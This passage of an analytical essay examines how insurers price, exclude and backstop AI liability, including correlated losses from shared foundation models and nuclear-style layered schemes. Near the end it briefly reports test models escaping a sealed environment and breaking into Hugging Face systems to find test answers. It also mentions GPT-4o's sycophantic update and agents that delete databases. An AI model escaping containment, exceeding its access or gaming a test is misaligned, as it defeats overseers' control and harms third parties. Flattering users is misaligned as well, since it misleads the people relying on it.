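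Schwarcz and Wolff think AI systems are, if anything, harder to assess than ordinary computer networks. They are probably right about an agent with access to a company's payments, email and customer records. A chatbot with one narrow job seems easier to assess, since a tester can ask it thousands of questions in an afternoon. Armilla says it examines the system itself, which would be an improvement on a questionnaire. It is unclear whether Armilla can keep doing this while competing with rivals that don't.

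They make an exception for narrow areas where AI has been in use for some time, such as performance guarantees. Armilla's warranty is one of these. It depends on an accuracy figure that a test can measure, so the insurer doesn't need to predict whether anyone will sue. At the premiums in the 2024 sample terms, the insurer would break even, before expenses, if three to five of every hundred warranties paid out in full each year. A few hundred warranties would show whether the actual rate was close to that, but the pricing of a $25 million liability policy can't be checked that quickly. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that narrow guarantees do not cover the AI safety risks that people usually want insurers to regulate.

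### Who loses when the price is too low

If the true chance of a $25 million loss is one in 1,000 a year, the fair premium before expenses is $25,000. An insurer that charges $10,000 will take customers from one that charges $30,000. On 500 one-year policies, it will collect $5 million against expected losses of $12.5 million, but there is a 61% chance that it will have no claims and its price will appear sound. Its more careful rival must then cut its own price or lose business.

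Insurers can underprice AI risk without being reckless. If ten insurers make honest estimates from limited data, some will estimate too low, and customers will tend to choose the lowest quote. Economists call this the winner's curse. An insurer can cut its price further by skipping the inspection. Under the same 2024 terms, Armilla's assessment cost at least as much as the warranty on a $200,000 model, so a competitor that accepted the vendor's accuracy claims without testing them could have charged far less in total.

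Adverse selection makes under-pricing worse. When an insurer cannot tell riskier customers from safer ones, the riskier ones tend to be keener to buy cover. If half of all applicants will cost $20,000 a year and the other half $60,000, a single price of $40,000 covers the average cost. But some of the safer firms will find that too expensive and leave, and the insurer will lose money on those that remain. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, firms that used generative AI extensively, or had already had serious incidents, tended to be more interested in cover. This is only weak evidence of adverse selection, because an insurer can ask about heavy use and past incidents and charge for them. The greater danger comes from what it cannot easily see, such as whether staff read the chatbot's transcripts. Testing the model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

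An MGA such as Armilla probably has less incentive to price accurately than the insurers behind it, which bear most of the losses. If it kept 20% of premiums as commission, it would earn $1 million on the 500 under-priced policies, however much those insurers lost on them.

Contracts with MGAs often address this with a profit commission, a bonus paid when claims stay low, and some require the MGA to bear part of the losses. Armilla does not appear to have published its terms. A profit commission works well when losses are small and frequent, because bad pricing soon shows up in the results, but it can reward underpricing when losses are rare and large. In this example, the MGA would have a 61% chance of collecting its bonus on policies sold at less than half the fair price, unless the contract delayed payment for years or let the insurers take the money back. Chaucer and Greenlight Re's investments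 in Armilla probably give them a closer view of its underwriting, but also a reason to want it to grow.

### Will the information improve?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover some of this liability without mentioning AI, and the first policies to expressly cover AI remind them of early cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They would also divide AI liability into categories, so that uncertainty about one kind of claim need not delay coverage for another.

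This is a good answer to anyone who thinks insurers will never sell much AI cover, but it doesn't address Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that cyber insurance became a large business without making its customers much safer. Kenneth Abraham may well agree with both points, since he also co-wrote the main sceptical article on regulation by insurance.

Insurers can start pricing AI risk before they have a long claims history. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, recommends that they first look at what a system has permission to do, since an agent that can move money is riskier than one that drafts memos, even if both run on the same model. They would then examine the customer's controls, work through hypothetical failures, and use cost estimates from similar kinds of insurance. Cyber insurers began in a similar way. The method at least makes insurers state their assumptions, but early prices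 would still depend heavily on opinions like those in the Lloyd's survey. Zhu also wants insurers to record AI as the cause of a claim from the beginning. If they file early claims under general headings such as "cyber", they will lose the evidence they need to improve their pricing.

Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026), a memo from the Fletcher School, where Wolff teaches, acknowledges that cyber insurers' advice improved somewhat as data accumulated. It predicts that AI will be harder, but says disclosure rules could widen the range of risks that insurers can price.

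CSIS proposes an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily, but the law would require them to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It removes names from reports and gives reporters some protection from punishment, so pilots and controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year. Schwarcz and Wolff, who disagree with CSIS about much else, also want mandatory reporting.

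Such a database would help insurers discover how AI fails. It would help them less in setting prices unless it also recorded how many systems were in use and what each failure cost. Insurers could get closer to those figures by pooling their own records, because they know how many policies they have sold and how much they have paid in claims.

AIUC, a competitor of Armilla, has tried to address the shortage of inspections by requiring customers to be certified under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. Certification involves outside evaluations every quarter, which are better than an annual questionnaire. But an insurer also needs to know whether certified agents produce fewer or cheaper claims, and only claims data can establish that. Critics cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* have pointed out that AIUC benefits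 if the market grows. Trout, who works at AIUC, acknowledged in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that outside verification could turn into box-ticking.

A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 allows the state to license up to five independent verification organisations in a pilot that starts in July 2027. The state decides which harms the verifiers should prevent, and the verifiers write the technical tests and check particular uses of AI against them. Companies can choose whether to take part, and those that pass can use the result as evidence in court.

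CSIS strongly favours this approach. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and sponsored the CSIS paper, which discloses both facts. CSIS is therefore not a disinterested judge of the proposal, though that is no reason to dismiss it. Weil's doubts about paid auditors also apply to these verifiers, because developers could shop around for a lenient one, much as banks once did for favourable credit ratings. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a licence and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier could still lose a customer by being strict. CSIS's better argument is that an insurer relying on the verification would still have its own money at stake.

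Passing the tests could also make lawsuits against a company harder to win, which again raises the worry that claims could fall without a reduction in harm.

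## Which AI losses are too large or too correlated for private insurers?

Better data would help an insurer estimate how often one chatbot fails and what the failure costs, but the insurer could still be ruined if thousands of chatbots failed together. An insurer can promise to pay far more than it owns because its customers' losses mostly happen at different times, so premiums from customers without losses cover the claims of the others. This is called pooling, and it stops working when one cause leads to losses for most customers in the same year.

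### What a small correlation does

The variance of an insurer's total losses measures how far its yearly bill is likely to stray from the average. For a pool of similar policies, it equals:

nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of policies, σ² is the variance of the yearly loss on one policy, and ρ is the correlation between the losses on any two policies. The correlation is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is in dollars.

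Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. It should expect to pay $10 million a year, however correlated the losses are. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $3 million, and $20 million would almost always cover the claims. If the correlation between any two policies' losses is 0.05, the standard deviation is about $22 million.

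Selling more policies helps only when losses are independent. With 10,000 independent policies, the standard deviation falls from 31% of expected losses to 10%. If losses have a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation stays above 220% of expected losses however many policies the insurer sells.

A correlation of only 0.05 can come from a shared failure that has a one-in-2,000 chance each year of hitting all 1,000 policyholders, while their other losses remain independent. That failure would cost the insurer $1 billion, or a century of expected losses. In a typical year without it, the insurer would see nine or ten unrelated claims and no sign of danger. An insurer that overlooked the shared failure would set its premiums only 5% too low. It might also satisfy its regulator, since capital rules typically require insurers to survive a one-in-200-year loss, according to Trout and colleagues.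 In this example, that loss is only about $18 million.

Many companies rely on the same foundation models, so a single fault could plausibly harm many of them at once. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A thousand retailers, lenders and clinics may look unrelated to an underwriter but all depend on the same model. If a fault in it cost each of them $5 million, Armilla's coverage limit for a single model, insurers would owe $5 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

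Companies can share other weaknesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. A single appeal ruling could make thousands of companies liable for something they had thought was safe. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Agents from different companies could also trigger harmful actions in one another, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes.

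The danger may be smaller than the 80% figure suggests. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that spread from agent to agent, but none has yet caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues point out that most companies building on foundation models keep a backup from another provider, and that providers fix flaws quickly. A backup protects well against an outage, which everyone notices, but much less well against a model that gives bad financial advice, because nobody knows to switch until complaints arrive.

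CSIS seems to draw too sharp a contrast between cyber and AI insurance. It argues that cyber insurers had an easier problem, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. But it also cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one security firm's faulty update disabled computers around the world. Cyber insurers have also modelled large cloud outages for years, and AI insurers could draw on that work.

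### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the criteria to generative AI and found that it fails three of them under traditional insurance models.

| Criterion | What insurance needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
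|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Accidental losses with a recognisable pattern | Without systematic testing, insurers cannot tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss (**violated**) | A worst case that insurers can afford | Bad code, or failures in healthcare or finance, could cause very large losses |
| Average loss (**violated**) | Moderate losses per incident | Fines and misinformation can make typical losses high |
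| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Records are few and uses vary, though frequency should be sufficient in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry (**violated**) | Customers who know little more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage their AI |
| Adequate premiums | Prices that cover losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
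| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

(CSIS gives the same three failures in its main discussion of the test, but its list of key judgments replaces average loss with loss frequency.)

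Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. The larger problem is that they rate generative AI as a single risk. An insurer that sells a retailer $5 million of cover for a chatbot knows the most it can lose on that retailer, but not how many other customers will claim for the same reason. The verdict on maximum loss therefore applies much better to an insurer's whole collection of policies, or to a model developer, than to one chatbot. Jia and colleagues also find that traditional AI, which predicts or classifies within a narrow task, meets the criteria relatively well. The loan-decision model that Armilla insures is probably traditional AI.

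### Exclusions and silence

So far insurers have controlled shared losses with low limits and exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers adopt. Its exclusion of generative AI from commercial general liability insurance, the standard business cover for injury and property damage, took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, most using the office's templates. In July, Verisk confirmed it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

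The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed much broader wording that would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer slipped on a shop's wet floor and alleged that AI had scheduled the cleaners, the shop could lose its cover even if the allegation was false. CSIS reasonably calls this wording excessive.

Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower exclusion, for losses that begin with a failure at the foundation-model provider. This addresses the correlation problem directly, but it is hard to apply. If a retailer's chatbot invented a refund policy, the insurer might have to run the same questions through the underlying model to find out whether the model or the retailer's instructions were at fault. If the model was at fault, the company that sold the chatbot could find that its insurance excluded the mistakes it had bought cover for.

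Most insurance policies still neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. RAND's September 2026 report divides insurers into those that cover these losses, those that exclude them and those that stay silent, and Hinton's account of the report puts most insurers in the silent group. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC, which led that work, sells insurance that explicitly covers AI losses, but the estimate is consistent with Hinton's account.

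Policies that don't mention AI can mislead customers as well as insurers. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed their existing insurance covered generative AI, and some of them may be wrong. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Those claims were not about AI, but the case shows that a company may not learn the limits of its cover until it is sued.

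Lloyd's dealt with silent cyber cover in 2019 by telling its insurers to state whether each policy included or excluded cyber losses. CSIS and Trout and colleagues want a deadline for insurers to do the same for AI losses. This would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but companies would learn about gaps in their cover before they had a loss.

CSIS says that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal", because businesses often cannot carry on activities they cannot insure. This is true where a lender or large customer requires insurance. But the state approvals that CSIS cites merely allow insurers to exclude AI. AIG, for example, obtained this option and said it had no plans to use it.

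CSIS also cites an Aon table, reproduced by Jia and colleagues, that matches 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of insurance and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. CSIS uses the table to illustrate insurers' retreat, but it is adapted from a 2023 document, and many of the exclusions have little to do with AI. For example, employment insurance isn't expected to cover a product recall, whether or not AI is involved.

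Businesses have not yet behaved as though AI were uninsurable. Their spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, when few of them had cover that mentioned AI. That may be partly because so many assumed they were covered, so a better test will be how they behave as insurers add exclusions to policies that had not mentioned AI. Insurers are withdrawing mainly from covering AI under standard policies, and some are adding cover for it. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Cowbell's agent policy followed in November.

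When insurers do withdraw coverage, the withdrawal is a poor form of regulation because a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless chatbot owners alike.

### Cover for the model developers

The companies that build foundation models have more to lose than their customers and cannot buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement of five times that amount from its own funds.

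Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can help a company set money aside for losses and give it access to reinsurance. Unless the captive buys reinsurance, the company still pays for its own losses, and no outsider has money at stake in its safety.

Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months, though OpenAI separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. If a retailer pays $50,000 a year for a model and a fault in it leads to a $5 million claim, the retailer could recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI. The retailer's insurer could normally recover money from whoever caused the loss, but the same cap would apply. Such contracts spread the cost of one developer's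 mistake among thousands of customers and their insurers, which helps create the correlated losses that insurers fear.

### Nuclear layers and terrorism backstops

Insurers call a loss catastrophic when it reaches the hundreds of millions of dollars. Writers on AI policy often reserve the word for much worse events. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb losses in the low tens of billions, with some strain. They call losses above about $50 billion "societal-scale" and expect governments to provide most of the cover for them.

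The American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers declined to cover nuclear power on their own. It has three layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. Trout and colleagues outline a similar structure for AI. In CSIS's reading, private insurers would pay about the first $500 million, and an industry pool would pay the next layer, up to the low tens of billions.

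Terrorism insurance offers a simpler model. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies. Borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, major building projects stopped, and airlines could not fly until the government intervened. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 then promised federal money for the largest losses. Britain had created its own scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after IRA bombings led reinsurers to leave the market.

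Trout and colleagues regard the American terrorism scheme as a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They and CSIS prefer layered coverage like the nuclear industry's, because the AI industry would pay before the taxpayer does. Each company would then have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety as well as its own.

Layers reduce moral hazard without removing it. Suppose the industry's share were capped at $20 billion. A $500 billion accident would do fifty times as much damage as a $10 billion one, but it would cost the companies that could prevent it only twice as much. The government could reduce the remaining hazard by charging for its layer and requiring security measures as a condition of coverage.

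CSIS says that its proposed backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out. This overlooks that developers may take more risks once they know that somebody else will cover the worst losses. However, a government would probably have to rescue victims and important companies after a disaster anyway. If developers already count on this, a formal scheme that charges them for the cover could make them more careful.

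The nuclear comparison has limits, as CSIS explains. One federal agency oversees America's roughly one hundred commercial reactors, and an accident happens at a known place. AI models are embedded in millions of business processes, and one defect could cause losses in thousands of them. The comparison works better if the law makes the developer responsible for the whole loss, as nuclear law does with plant operators. Insurers would then have one policyholder to inspect instead of thousands, though the loss would be just as large. This arrangement would work poorly for a freely downloadable model whose developer could not pay.

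Losses are also harder to share among so few developers. If the owners of a hundred reactors divide $13 billion, they owe about $130 million per reactor. If five AI developers divided $20 billion, each would owe $4 billion. The largest technology companies could pay that, but a newer developer might go bankrupt paying for a competitor's accident.

Any backstop also needs a trigger, a definition of the event that releases the money. Bad drafting can lead to expensive disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack damaged the drug company Merck in 2017, Merck's insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The dispute over about $1.4 billion ended only in January 2024. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance which foundation-model failures count, how large the combined losses must be and who certifies them.

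Even a careful definition might miss important cases. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. If such an update led to harmful advice, lawyers could argue over whether each conversation was a separate event. A powerful new model could also help criminals attack thousands of companies while working as designed, so a trigger that required a defect would not apply.

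In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to find the answers to a hacking test. The damage was small, but a trigger limited to products on sale would not have applied.

Catastrophe bonds depend on precise triggers too. Investors lend money to an insurer, which keeps it to pay claims if a specified disaster occurs. These bonds can bring in capital from outside the insurance industry, and their prices might reveal what investors think of the danger, though investors know far less about a model than its developer does. They provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market, which suggests they would play a modest role in AI.

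### A narrower mandate

Trout favours an insurance mandate for frontier developers, limited to catastrophic risks. It would encourage a specialised insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. A developer could not meet the mandate through a pure captive, which is an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks. A judgment-proof firm, which cannot pay all the damages it might owe, is reluctant to buy full cover, and a mandate addresses that reluctance.

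An advantage of a mutual is that its members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to inspect one another and share the cost of safety research. The nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has done something similar. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s nuclear insurers' estimates of accident risk were remarkably accurate despite very little data, and attribute much of this accuracy to engineers and inspections on site.

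It is less clear that AI companies would cooperate so well. American utilities mostly served separate regions and had little to gain by hiding safety methods from each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their research. They might agree on good standards, or only on standards convenient to all of them. An insurer with its own capital at risk would be a useful check on this, but the $300 million reportedly available to OpenAI suggests such an insurer could not yet cover much of the loss. AI models also change every few months, so inspectors would have less time to learn about each one than they had with a reactor.

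Requiring developers to carry $1 billion of cover would do little to make them pay for a $100 billion disaster, but no private insurer could supply $100 billion of cover, so requiring that much would amount to a ban unless the government took most of the risk. Trout's mandate therefore needs further layers of cover above it, something like those used for nuclear power. It would also need a legal definition of the catastrophes it covers, although applying one to a few developers should be easier than applying it to every business that uses their models.

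### Losses that no payment can repair

Even a generous scheme would cover only a small fraction of the losses from the worst events AI researchers discuss. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from the COVID-19 pandemic at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. If terrorists used AI to cause comparable losses, a $20 billion industry pool would cover about 0.2% of them.

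Insurance cannot cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim the money, award it or pay it. The threat of having to pay also gives an insurer no more financial reason to prevent extinction than to prevent a smaller disaster that would bankrupt it. An insurer with $20 billion would lose all of it in either case, so it is effectively judgment-proof for losses above that amount.

Trout and colleagues hope that insurers could reduce the danger indirectly by covering lesser disasters with similar causes. For example, an AI system might escape human control in a limited way and damage some computers before a more serious escape. An insurer covering the damage would want better containment, which might also prevent something worse. This hope is sensible where the causes are the same. But an insurer might instead pay for safeguards against common accidents, such as backups for databases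 that agents delete, which would not protect against a biological weapon.

Requiring insurers to estimate losses from severe AI scenarios could help even before they sell cover for them. Every year the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office asks terrorism insurers to estimate their losses from a particular attack, and Trout and colleagues suggest choosing one that involves AI. Insurers would then have to find out how many of their customers depend on the same AI model, which nobody tracks systematically. The estimates would be rough, but they could still show a $1 billion exposure in a pool that had never produced more than $20 million of claims in a year.

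Such an exercise would mainly make insurers more careful about their own solvency. It would influence developers only if the results affected their premiums or the conditions for getting cover. For the most extreme risks, a government would also have to decide how much weight to give the harm beyond what any insurer's assets could cover, because no insurer would voluntarily include it in a premium.
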